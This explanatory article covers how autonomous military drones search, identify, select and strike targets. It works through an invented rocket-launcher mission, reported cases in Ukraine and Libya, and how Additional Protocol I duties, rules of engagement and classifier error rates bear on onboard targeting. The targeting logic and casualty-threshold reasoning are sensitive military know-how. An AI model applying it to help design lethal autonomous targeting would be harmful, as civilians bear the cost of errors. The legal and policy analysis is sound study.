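# How Autonomous Military Drones Make Decisions Under Legal and Ethical Constraints

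## What an autonomous drone decides for itself

An autonomous military drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually a small aircraft, that can find and attack a target without further human commands after launch. Most armed drones instead have a pilot who flies them by radio, watches the video and gives the order to strike. Over the past two years, both armies in the war in Ukraine have moved parts of that work onto computers aboard the drone. Governments have argued in Geneva for more than a decade about how much of it a machine should be allowed to do. The law of war, formally international humanitarian law (IHL), already applies to these weapons. How a drone could comply with it depends on which decisions the drone makes.

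Autonomous weapons are usually defined by what they do. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Engagement means the use of force against one selected target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human has selected, even if it steers itself to them. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat the American definition as the best example of a "standard view" shared by many states, scholars and campaign groups. They also point out that it covers landmines and decades-old missile interceptors. British doctrine once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, so the Ministry of Defence could say that it had no autonomous systems.

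The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, uses nearly the same definition as the United States but adds that the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

### The steps of an engagement

In an invented example, a multirotor drone, which hovers on several propellers, has two hours to search a 10 km by 10 km area for mobile rocket launchers. Soon after take-off, enemy jamming cuts its radio link for the rest of the mission. There is a hospital in the area, and the drone's orders forbid any strike within 300 m of it.

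The drone begins by searching the 100 km² box. To cover it once in two hours while flying at 50 km/h, the drone would need cameras that take in a strip 1 km wide. It will probably see most places only once and miss any later changes there.

The drone's software then detects an object by marking something that stands out from the background, which may be a lorry-sized shape at the edge of a wood. It identifies the object by assigning it to a class, such as rocket launcher, fuel tanker or bus. It tracks the object by following it from one video frame to the next while both the object and the drone move. *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны*, an article in the Russian magazine Expert, describes these three tasks as determining where the object is, what it looks like, and where it has moved.

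Suppose the drone has found two launchers and a vehicle that might be a third. In the selection step, it chooses which of them to attack. An autonomous weapon does this by comparing sensor readings of heat, movement, shape and speed with a stored description called a target profile (Outlook India, *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, 2026).

Deciding whether to attack should be a separate step from selecting a target. It means determining whether force is permissible against a particular launcher at that moment, given how far it is from a hospital, who is standing nearby, and whether the orders still apply. In a simple weapon, selection and decision are the same step. If the program tells the drone to dive at the first object that matches the target profile, recognizing a match is the decision to attack, and the software checks nothing else before the drone dives.

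During the strike, the drone mostly steers. Afterwards, somebody has to assess what it hit and whom it hurt. A loitering munition destroys itself on impact and cannot do this, so either another drone makes the assessment or no one does.

### Who performs which step

Designs divide these steps between person and machine in different ways. The arrangements below are typical ones, and real weapons mix them.

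| Step | Remotely piloted | Semi-autonomous | Supervised autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Human | Human, sometimes with automatic navigation | Machine | Machine |
| Detect | Human, perhaps with software prompts | Human or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Human | Human confirms | Machine | Machine |
| Track | Human | Machine, after the human locks the target | Machine | Machine |
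| Select | Human | Human | Machine | Machine |
| Decide | Human | Human | Machine, with a human able to veto | Machine |
| Strike | Human steers | Machine steers | Machine steers, human can abort | Machine steers |
| Assess | Human | Human, often through a second drone | Human or machine | Human afterwards, if anyone |

Soldiers and diplomats often describe the human as in the loop, on the loop (supervising) or out of the loop. Outlook India notes that these are not universally agreed legal categories, and that how much control an operator really has depends on whether they can intervene before the engagement. Supervised drones count as autonomous, unlike semi-autonomous ones. The American definition expressly includes weapons that operators can override, provided the weapons can select and engage targets without further input.

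A person can supervise a drone only while the communications link works. In the example, a supervised drone becomes fully autonomous when the jamming starts, unless it is programmed to break off.

One hit by a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small craft that its pilot steers through an onboard camera, takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They include the pilot, someone watching sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the decision. Software can also do part of the target selection long before take-off. Press reports describe Israeli systems that generate and rank targets for a person to approve, but Israel's military rejects that description. CSIS argues that command software that selected targets and directed force without such approval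 would itself be an autonomous weapon, whatever drone carried the explosive.

### Why the decisions move on board

Jamming is the main reason for making drones autonomous. A piloted drone needs a continuous link to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire. Both armies in Ukraine jam so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they arrive, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. To get around this, some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect, and others relay one another's signals. Onboard software removes the need for a link, and a drone that neither sends nor receives signals also doesn't reveal its operator's location.

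Speed is another reason to leave decisions to the onboard software. At 100 km/h a drone covers its last 500 m in 18 seconds, which gives a person little time to study a shaking picture and correct the aim. An operator's attention is also limited, so the more drones one person handles, the more often they have to leave a decision to the software, as Expert observes of swarms.

These reasons justify different amounts of autonomy. Jamming in the last few hundred metres is a reason to automate the steering, but it is a reason to automate the choice of target only if the drone must keep searching where it has no link to its operator. In the example, jamming removes the human from the decision. Speed matters less, since a multirotor can hover and watch a parked launcher for a while.

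### Finishing an attack and choosing a target

The most common form of autonomy in Ukraine is what soldiers call last-mile autonomy. An operator finds a target on the video and designates it. The software locks on to that patch of the image, follows it and steers the drone in, even if jamming then cuts the link. The Lupynis-10-TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law, hands control to its onboard computer for about the last 500 m. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use it. The firm also sells the guidance module separately, from $150, and claims that it raises hit rates two to five times. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. In the ministry's own tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly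 armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls.

In all these cases, a person selected the target before the link failed, so that choice still stands after the link is lost. According to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose regiment flies such drones, told reporters that they lock onto targets, track them and steer themselves over the final metres, but do not select targets without an operator.

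A drone that chooses its own target is given a category of target and an area, and no person picks out the object it will hit. Autonomous and semi-autonomous drones can share an airframe, a camera and a computer. Hindustan Times notes that only the software and the human's part in the final decision separate them, so proof of which kind was used may have to come from the wreckage. The distinction can also blur in flight. Suppose an operator locks a drone on to a lorry, the lorry passes behind some trees, and the drone picks up and attacks a different lorry on the far side. Nobody selected that second lorry, although everyone involved believed they were using a semi-autonomous weapon.

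### What has happened on the battlefield

The oldest of the disputed cases comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel's report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter might have operated autonomously there, but nobody confirmed a death, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. Even good evidence that a drone can attack without a communications link would not show that it did so on a given day.

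In June 2026, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, made a bolder claim to *New Scientist* about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. He said ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to destroy whatever their recognition software found in a set area. The operators had no video and could not stop them. Piloted drones sent afterwards found a couple of dead soldiers and a wrecked lorry. Glavcom adds that no recording of the attack exists, and that a defence ministry ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack kept such attacks from becoming regular practice.

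Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) qualifies its account with "if true", which seems right because the claim comes from a manufacturer. An inspection afterward can establish that soldiers are dead, but on an active front it provides little evidence of what killed them and none of how the software classified them.

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, is better because investigators had hardware to examine. On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian Molniya drones flew at a petrol station there. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near sheltering people, killing three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence behind a *New York Times* investigation of the attack. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals, and none was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred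 dollars, in the wreckage of drones used against the city. One module was unencrypted, so specialists could read its stored terrain images and the code listing what the drone was to recognise and attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia confirmed the parts' identity from photographs.

The evidence is incomplete. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the *Times* article; reporters photographed modules from two other drones. The interpretation of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war.

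What the operators left for the drone to decide is also less clear than the headlines suggest. In most accounts, they sent it to a particular petrol station, where the software picked an object to hit, probably propane tanks. If the station counts as the target, a person selected it and the software chose only the aim point. But Hindustan Times says the operators designated no target at all, and *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, also draws on the *Times* to report that the modules could identify a range of possible targets. These reports make it more likely that the drone chose its own target, though the difference between choosing a target and choosing an aim point is small.

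In Zaporizhzhia, the drone hit a building on its way to an object, killing three people who were not its target. The case is therefore evidence that a machine's choice of target can lead to civilian deaths. Bakhmut is the only case in which machines are claimed to have targeted people.

The distinction helps make sense of a disagreement in the press in November 2026. On 13 November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, cited these two incidents as evidence that autonomous machines had already killed soldiers and civilians. Three days later, a public-radio report from Geneva, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, stated that the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza "are still controlled remotely by humans", and cited experts who think weapons that choose and kill targets on their own are months away. The report gives no source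 for the first statement and does not mention Zaporizhzhia. Later that month, the Turkish outlet Anews wrote more carefully that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack.

Some of the dispute is over what "autonomous" means. CSIS writes that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", yet calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous. These statements are consistent if end-to-end autonomy means, as CSIS describes it, that a drone takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and works out how to strike it. Selecting and engaging a target requires much less, and a narrow classifier, software that recognises a single class of object, can do it on a consumer circuit board.

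On this evidence, the radio report's statement is too broad for Ukraine. It fits most strikes there, because both sides have used machine vision at scale only after an operator has chosen the target. But drones have very probably chosen objects to attack. The claim that a drone has chosen a person to attack depends on Kokhanovskyy's word.

Reports since then suggest wider use. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said in October that every day near Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian forces were detecting dozens of Molniya drones able to find their own targets, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) cites the analyst Rob Lee as saying in December that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. In Russian-annexed Crimea, Ukraine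 has been testing drones that select their own targets, and no deaths had been reported as of August.

### The limits a drone works under

A drone that selects its own targets works under four kinds of limit. IHL protects civilians and restricts what anyone may attack. Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when and how to use force, and they are often stricter than the law. The 300 m zone in the example is a rule of engagement, because the law protects the hospital but sets no such distance. Commander's intent is the purpose behind the orders, which lets a subordinate act sensibly in situations the orders don't cover. If the purpose is to stop rockets falling on a town, a burnt-out launcher is not worth a munition, even though it may still match the target profile. Ethical limits are those the drone's users accept beyond law and orders, such as refusing to let a machine attack people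 at all.

Some of these limits are rules, which one can apply by checking stated facts. For example, the software computes the distance between the aim point and the hospital, and refuses the strike if that distance is less than 300 m. Others are standards, which require an evaluation of the case. The law's ban on "excessive" civilian harm is a standard because no measurement alone can determine what is excessive.

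A constraint is a condition that an action must meet, however much the mission would gain by breaking it. A penalty, by contrast, can be outweighed. Suppose the software scores each possible strike, adding 100 points for destroying a launcher and subtracting 80 for hitting inside the hospital zone. A strike that does both scores 20, so the drone attacks. If the zone is a constraint, the software discards every strike inside it before scoring begins, even one that would destroy a launcher worth 1,000 points. Both rules and standards can serve as constraints, but software can enforce a constraint only if it can determine whether the condition is met.

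Suppose that forty minutes into the jamming, the drone finds a launcher with an ambulance parked beside it, 320 m from the hospital. The distance rule allows the strike, but the standard requires a judgment about whether the expected harm would be excessive. The people who could make that judgment cannot see the drone's images because of the jamming.

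## Which legal duties can be written as rules, and which need judgement

Before take-off, the officers who sent the drone after the launchers could write some, but not all, of the law into its software as conditions to check. Once jamming has cut the link, the drone can use only those conditions.

Most of the relevant duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. These six must still obey customary law, the rules that states follow in practice because they regard them as binding. According to the ICRC, the rules on conducting hostilities exist in customary law as well as in the Protocol, and the customary versions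 also apply in civil wars.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013) treats distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds even states outside the relevant treaty, such as the United States. Schmitt, who taught at the US Naval War College, was responding to a call by Human Rights Watch for a ban on autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans some of these weapons and restricts the rest. Schmitt and the ICRC agree on most of what the duties require and disagree mainly about how much a commander can decide in advance.

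### Three kinds of test

A place-and-time check compares a position or a clock reading with a stored number, for example to confirm that the aim point lies inside the search area. An identity check establishes what an object or a person is, such as a launcher, a bus or a wounded soldier. An evaluation weighs things that have no common unit, such as civilian lives and military gain.

Place-and-time checks are rules, and evaluations apply standards. Identity checks can be rules or apply standards. A lorry's shape shows whether it carries rocket tubes, but there may be no visible sign of whether an ordinary lorry is working for the enemy army.

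The ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* has few rules that can be checked from place and time alone, but its articles on medical aircraft show how the law can create one. Under Articles 27 and 29, a medical aircraft keeps its full protection over enemy-held land only if the enemy agreed to the flight beforehand. The request must include a flight plan, and both sides must pass the details quickly to their units. An air-defence computer can then compare an aircraft's position and time with the plan. Near the front line, a medical aircraft without an agreement flies at its own risk. Forces there have no flight plan to check, so they have to rely on identifying the aircraft, and they must respect it once they recognise it as medical.

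### Attacking only lawful targets

Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

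A rocket launcher meets the first condition by nature, because it is always a weapon, while a hotel meets it by use, and only while troops are staying there. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, because a target profile can describe such objects fairly well. For example, a merchant ship is unlikely to match the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine. But a profile of a utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over will also match similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

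The second condition requires some judgement even for the launcher, because destroying a burnt-out launcher brings no advantage. The planners can have the software check whether the vehicle is warm or has moved, but a drone that relies on these signs of an advantage will sometimes be wrong.

Countries also differ on which targets are lawful. The United States accepts the definition in Article 52, but its naval handbook extends it to objects that sustain the enemy's war effort, such as oil exports. Schmitt describes this extension as controversial. Programmers in different countries could therefore get different legal advice on whether to add fuel tankers to the target profile.

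People are harder to classify than vehicles. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he wants them for himself, but if he is taking them to the other side, he is directly participating in hostilities and soldiers may attack him for as long as that lasts. A camera would record the same theft in both cases. The ICRC concludes that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

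Others think critics overstate the difficulty. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the principle and define autonomous weapons too broadly. A draft resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) accepts that well-designed autonomous weapons could comply with distinction if they were programmed to strike only military targets. That is easier to accept when the targets are launchers than when they are people, whose status can depend on what they intend.

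Limiting where a weapon operates can sometimes make up for its inability to recognise targets. Schmitt holds that a weapon that cannot tell lawful from unlawful targets may not operate where both are present, which leaves open its use in an empty desert or at sea. The ICRC likewise regards activating a weapon against troop carriers as an indiscriminate attack if its user could expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. If the planners know that no civilians are in the box, the drone needs to recognise much less. In the example, they know that civilians are present because the box contains a hospital.

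### Doubt and surrender

Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses.

The presumption reads like a rule, but the articles don't specify how much doubt triggers it. According to Schmitt, it applies only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hesitate. Such an attacker would consider the target's military value, the danger to their own force and the likelihood of another chance to attack.

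Software could handle doubt by estimating the probability that a target is lawful. In Schmitt's examples, sensors that detect a child would lower the estimate, and sensors that detect someone firing a weapon would raise it. The drone would hold fire whenever the estimate fell below a threshold, such as 95 per cent. Applying the threshold can be written as a rule, but choosing 95 over 80 or 99 takes judgement. The right figure changes with the setting, since Schmitt accepts more doubt on a "hot" battlefield than in a quieter place. He says attacks are indiscriminate if operators allow an unreasonable amount of doubt. This approach also depends on the software's percentages being accurate, which is far from certain.

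Lawyers generally regard the presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt as customary law, but they disagree about the equivalent presumption for objects. In response to that disagreement, the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber warfare, says that a force may attack an object whose status is in doubt only "following a careful assessment". Schmitt, who edited the manual, admits that this is tautological, and it gives a programmer no test to encode.

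Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because of wounds, sickness or surrender. The ICRC points out that there is no agreed signal for surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle to raise his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. Article 37 is meant to keep such signals trustworthy, and it prohibits pretending to surrender in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy who believes it.

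Suppose the launcher's crew hear the drone, climb down and raise their hands. The law now protects them from attack, but the launcher is still a weapon, and a warhead aimed at it would probably kill them. A drone that checks only vehicles would continue its attack because the vehicle has not changed.

### Proportionality and precautions

Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The judgement therefore depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand. In Schmitt's example, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths, but the strike causes fifteen. The attacker does not violate the rule if five deaths would not have been excessive. The ICRC also counts foreseeable indirect harm, such as deaths after a strike cuts off a hospital's electricity.

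Military advantage is harder to estimate than harm. Destroying a command post brings a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, and destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops brings more than destroying one far behind the lines. States also disagree about what to count. Several, including Britain and Germany, consider the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this when the strikes are part of the same attack, as when loitering weapons destroy radars during an attack on an air-defence system. If a drone finds two unconnected launchers, each strike must be justified separately.

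The Protocol has no formula for how much civilian harm is acceptable for a given military advantage. Article 36 requires states to review the legality of new weapons, but Schmitt notes that these reviews generally leave out proportionality because it depends on the circumstances of each attack.

Article 57 requires an attacker to take precautions, including constant care to spare civilians and everything feasible to verify the target. The attacker must choose the weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, as far as feasible, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances prevent it. If two targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians less. "Feasible" means practically possible given the humanitarian and military circumstances, so most of these duties are standards.

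They still have practical consequences. Schmitt says an attacker must use another aircraft if it could help identify the target more reliably and the force could reasonably spare it. He also holds that the law forbids using an autonomous weapon when a human-controlled one would cause less harm, be at least as likely to succeed, and pose no significant risk to its operator. The ICRC agrees that the duty may require a different weapon. In the launcher mission, jamming rules out a radio-controlled drone, but the commander would have to consider one controlled through a fibre-optic cable if the cable was long enough.

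Article 57 also applies after an attack has begun. If it becomes clear that the target isn't a military objective, or that the harm would be excessive, the attacker must do whatever is feasible to call off or pause the attack. If communications are jammed, nobody at headquarters can find out either of these things. The ICRC infers from this duty that instructions given before an attack are not a sufficient precaution. It wants autonomous weapons to let a person intervene in time, or else to destroy or neutralise themselves. A programmed order to break off when a bus appears would help, but it covers only changes the planners thought of.

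In the launcher mission, the duties sort as follows. The first row comes from the drone's orders and the rest from the Protocol.

| Duty | What someone or something must establish | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Obey limits on area, time and distance | Is the aim point inside the box, within the two hours and at least 300 m from the hospital? | Place and time |
| Attack only military objectives (Articles 48 and 52) | Is the object a rocket launcher? | Identity |
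| Attack only where there is an advantage (Article 52) | Would destroying this launcher now bring one? | Evaluation, with some visible clues |
| Treat doubtful cases as civilian (Articles 50 and 52) | Is the estimated probability above the set figure? | Identity, but choosing the figure is an evaluation |
| Spare the wounded and surrendering (Article 41) | Are the crew giving up? | Identity, but the answer depends on context |
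| Protect medical vehicles (Article 21) | Is the vehicle beside the launcher an ambulance? | Identity |
| Avoid excessive civilian harm (Article 51) | Is the expected harm excessive for this launcher? | Evaluation |
| Verify the target (Article 57) | Has the attacker done everything feasible? | Evaluation, though orders can require a minimum, such as two views |
| Choose the less harmful target (Article 57) | Which of two similar launchers has fewer civilians nearby? | Identity and counting, once a person has judged the advantages similar |
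| Cancel or suspend (Article 57) | Has anything made the strike unlawful? | Identity for changes listed beforehand, evaluation for the rest |

Two of these tests can apply to an ambulance. The first is an identity check, because the drone may not aim at an ambulance. The second is the proportionality evaluation. The Protocol sets no distance around an ambulance within which all strikes must stop, so if the drone aims at the launcher nearby, the probable loss of the ambulance and its crew counts in that evaluation.

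### How militaries put numbers on civilian harm

Armed forces already calculate one side of proportionality. In the American method of collateral damage estimation, as Schmitt describes it, planners estimate the number of civilian casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, what nearby buildings are made of and how likely people are to be inside.

The calculation for a launcher might look like this, using invented numbers. Two medics are standing by the ambulance 10 m away, and each has an 80 per cent chance of death or injury. They add 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 expected casualties. Four people live in a farmhouse farther off. There is a 50 per cent chance that they are at home, and if they are, the walls reduce each person's chance of harm to 10 per cent. They add 4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2, for a total of 1.8 expected casualties.

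The estimate determines who has to approve the strike. Suppose a local commander may approve strikes with up to one expected casualty, a brigade commander may approve up to five, and anything higher needs approval from national headquarters. This strike, with 1.8 expected casualties, goes to the brigade commander, who then has to decide whether that number would be excessive.

These thresholds are policy and don't determine whether a strike is lawful, because the casualty estimate leaves out military advantage. A strike expected to cause 1.8 casualties may be lawful if it destroys a launcher that is about to fire on a town. The same expected harm may be excessive if the launcher has run out of rockets. A strike expected to cause 0.5 casualties can also be unlawful if it would achieve almost nothing.

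A drone without a communications link can't refer a case to a brigade commander. If its software treats the threshold as a ban, it will block some lawful strikes. If it treats every strike below the threshold as approved, it removes the commander's judgement from decisions the threshold was meant to assign to someone. Schmitt thinks software can probably estimate casualties about as reliably as the existing method, because that method already depends heavily on algorithms. He considers military advantage the harder problem.

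### Whether a commander can judge in advance

Schmitt proposes that a person make the comparison before the mission. The commander decides that destroying a tank generally justifies up to X civilian casualties, and the weapon may not exceed X. Because military advantage varies so much, he says, X must be very conservative, and operators must be able to adjust it for the area and the phase of the war. Software might then do a small part of the evaluation itself by making limited adjustments to X. It could raise X for a tank in a large group, because the group is a greater threat, or change it depending on whether a tank is heading towards the front.

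Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, also thinks that autonomous weapons could comply with the law. He denies that targeting decisions require subjective value judgements that a machine could not make. Having seen many violations by people in war zones, he expects better compliance from someone designing a weapon in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier under fire. A machine has no survival instinct, so it can wait longer before using force. But he insists that the weapon must constantly receive new information about military advantage.

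By contrast, Human Rights Watch argued in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that no one could program a robot to duplicate the psychological processes needed to assess proportionality. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe similarly says that the test depends on values and on interpretations of the particular situation, not on numbers. If so, setting X in advance is not yet a proportionality judgement, because there is no particular situation to interpret. A person would have to judge the actual launcher and the people around it, close to the time of the attack.

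The ICRC says people must make these judgements in context and cannot delegate them to machines. But it does not require a person to approve each strike. In its view, an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon, so the user must judge every strike it might make, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time while it is active, and must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits, and it would restrict the weapons to situations where no civilians are present.

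So Schmitt and the ICRC both allow a commander to judge in advance. Someone who launches a long-range missile also decides well before it lands, but usually knows what it will hit and what is nearby. The drone's commander knows neither, and the dispute is largely about whether a number can make up for not knowing. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality* (2025) also raises the possibility that IHL needs modification for these weapons, a question its abstract describes as neglected.

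### The launcher and the bus

Suppose the commander expects the launchers to be in woodland, away from people, and sets X at one expected casualty. Fifty minutes after take-off, a launcher leaves the trees and parks beside a bus. The drone recognises the bus but can't detect whether anyone is inside.

Schmitt holds that an autonomous weapon must count as civilian anything it can't satisfactorily identify as a lawful target. If the planners have programmed the software to treat buses as full of passengers, the estimate is far above one, and the drone doesn't strike. This complies with proportionality even if the bus turns out to be empty, because the rule prohibits some attacks and never requires one. But if the launcher is about to fire on a town, a person watching the video might judge a strike lawful and save lives.

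Suppose the commander expected the launchers to fire within minutes and set X at ten. The drone finds one beside a minibus and estimates that an attack would cause eight casualties. But since take-off, the launcher has fired its last rockets and begun to withdraw. The drone attacks because eight is less than ten, even though most of the advantage that justified that limit is gone. An officer with current information could have stopped the attack.

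This case fails Sassòli's condition because jamming prevents any update about military advantage. Schmitt could object that X was not conservative enough. The ICRC would object to using the weapon at all in an area with roads, a hospital and civilian traffic, where a bus near a launcher is foreseeable.

If the drone can't tell a launcher that is about to fire from one that has no rockets left, X has to be acceptable for the empty one, so it must be close to zero. The drone will then strike only where it detects almost no risk to civilians, which is similar in practice to the ICRC's restriction. The commander can judge in advance, but loses most of the flexibility that Schmitt hoped to gain from an adjustable limit.

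Even then, the bus may arrive during the final dive, so the software has to repeat its checks until the drone can no longer turn away. A limit on casualties also does not cover any harm that the software was not set up to count. If the bus is empty but is the hospital's only way to evacuate patients, destroying it could cause deaths that the estimate does not include.

### What rules of engagement add

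Rules of engagement can remove the need for many of these evaluations by forbidding some lawful strikes. For example, an order might allow an attack only if no other vehicle is within 100 m of the launcher. The drone would then leave both the bus and the ambulance alone without comparing lives with military advantage. It would only need to detect the vehicles and measure the distances.

Orders can also reduce the judgement a drone needs to meet other duties. If it is ordered to attack only launchers, it doesn't have to judge whom a lorry is working for. An order never to strike when people are visible near the launcher protects a surrendering crew without requiring the drone to interpret their gestures. Shortening the mission from two hours to twenty minutes leaves less time for the situation to change after the commander has judged it.

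Militaries already use autonomous weapons mostly within limits of this kind. The ICRC reports that the usual targets are missiles, radars and warships, that most of these weapons operate where civilians are absent or kept out, and that nearly all have a human supervisor who can intervene. The 2012 American policy, which Schmitt quotes, barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets if they lost their communications link, a condition that a computer can check.

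States have sometimes put similar limits into treaties. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions does not count a weapon as a cluster munition if, among other conditions, it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each one is designed to detect and engage a single target and can destroy and deactivate itself. The ICRC cites both treaties as models for regulating autonomous weapons. In both, states turned part of a general concern about indiscriminate harm into conditions that an engineer can test.

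Such limits can be too strict or too loose. The 300 m zone prevents a strike at 290 m even if the warhead is too small to affect the hospital. A strike that satisfies every order can still violate the law, as the one beside the ambulance might, so the orders can't replace the legal test. The enemy can also exploit the limits. If launcher crews learn that the drone never attacks near other vehicles, they have a reason to park beside buses, and a commander who keeps the rule will have to let some of those launchers escape.

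## How recognition errors affect every rule

A drone's software can apply an order to attack only rocket launchers by checking whether an object's class is "launcher". The class comes from a classifier, a program that sorts objects after training on labelled images, and classifiers make mistakes. If the classifier labels a timber lorry a launcher, and the lorry is inside the search area and more than 300 m from the hospital, it passes every check and the drone destroys it.

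The other rules depend on estimates too. An order to hold fire when another vehicle is within 100 m protects a bus only if the drone detects the bus. A limit on casualties requires a count of the people nearby. Even the hospital zone depends on the drone's estimate of its own position. If jamming also affects satellite navigation and that estimate is off by 30 m, a launcher measured at 320 m from the hospital may be only 290 m away. Planners can allow for this by widening the zone to 330 m, but there is no equally simple margin against mistaking a lorry for a launcher.

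### From an image to a probability

A camera supplies a grid of brightness values. A detector draws a box around each patch that resembles an object, and a classifier gives that patch a raw score for each class it was trained to recognize. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) describes the usual next step, a formula called softmax. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by their total, so the final scores add up to 1. Raw scores of 4 for launcher, 2 for tanker and 1 for bus become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

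These numbers may not match how often the classifier is right, even though they look like probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the objects it scores at 0.84 for launcher, 84 per cent are launchers. Engineers check this on labelled images kept out of training. If the classifier is overconfident, a common repair is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same constant before the softmax step. With a constant of 2, the launcher's score in the example drops from 0.84 to 0.63. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the classifier makes the same mistakes with lower confidence.

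Finally, the software compares the probability with a threshold. If the probability is higher, the software treats the object as a launcher in every later rule and usually leaves the uncertainty out of the calculation.

### Ten launchers among a thousand vehicles

Suppose the search area contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers. At one threshold, the classifier raises an alarm for 95 per cent of launchers and 2 per cent of other vehicles. With 990 other vehicles, that gives an average of 9.5 correct alarms and 19.8 false ones. Only about 32 per cent of the alarms are correct, so a drone that struck at every alarm would hit the wrong vehicle about two times out of three.

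With a stricter threshold, the drone might detect 70 per cent of launchers and raise false alarms for 0.1 per cent of other vehicles. About 88 per cent of its alarms would then be correct, but it would miss three launchers in ten.

| Setting | Launchers that raise an alarm | Other vehicles that raise an alarm | Share of alarms that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 2% false alarms | 9.5 of 10 | 19.8 of 990 | 32% |
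| 70% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 7 of 10 | 1.0 of 990 | 88% |
| First setting, two looks with independent errors | 9.0 of 10 | 0.4 of 990 | 96% |
| First setting, two looks, half the false alarms repeat | 9.0 of 10 | 9.9 of 990 | 48% |

The first result is so poor because launchers are rare in the search area, and if they have all left, every alarm is false. On a test set with equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, 98 per cent of the same classifier's alarms would be correct at the same threshold. A probability calibrated on that test set would therefore be far too high in the search area. Engineers can correct for this only if someone first estimates how many launchers are in the area.

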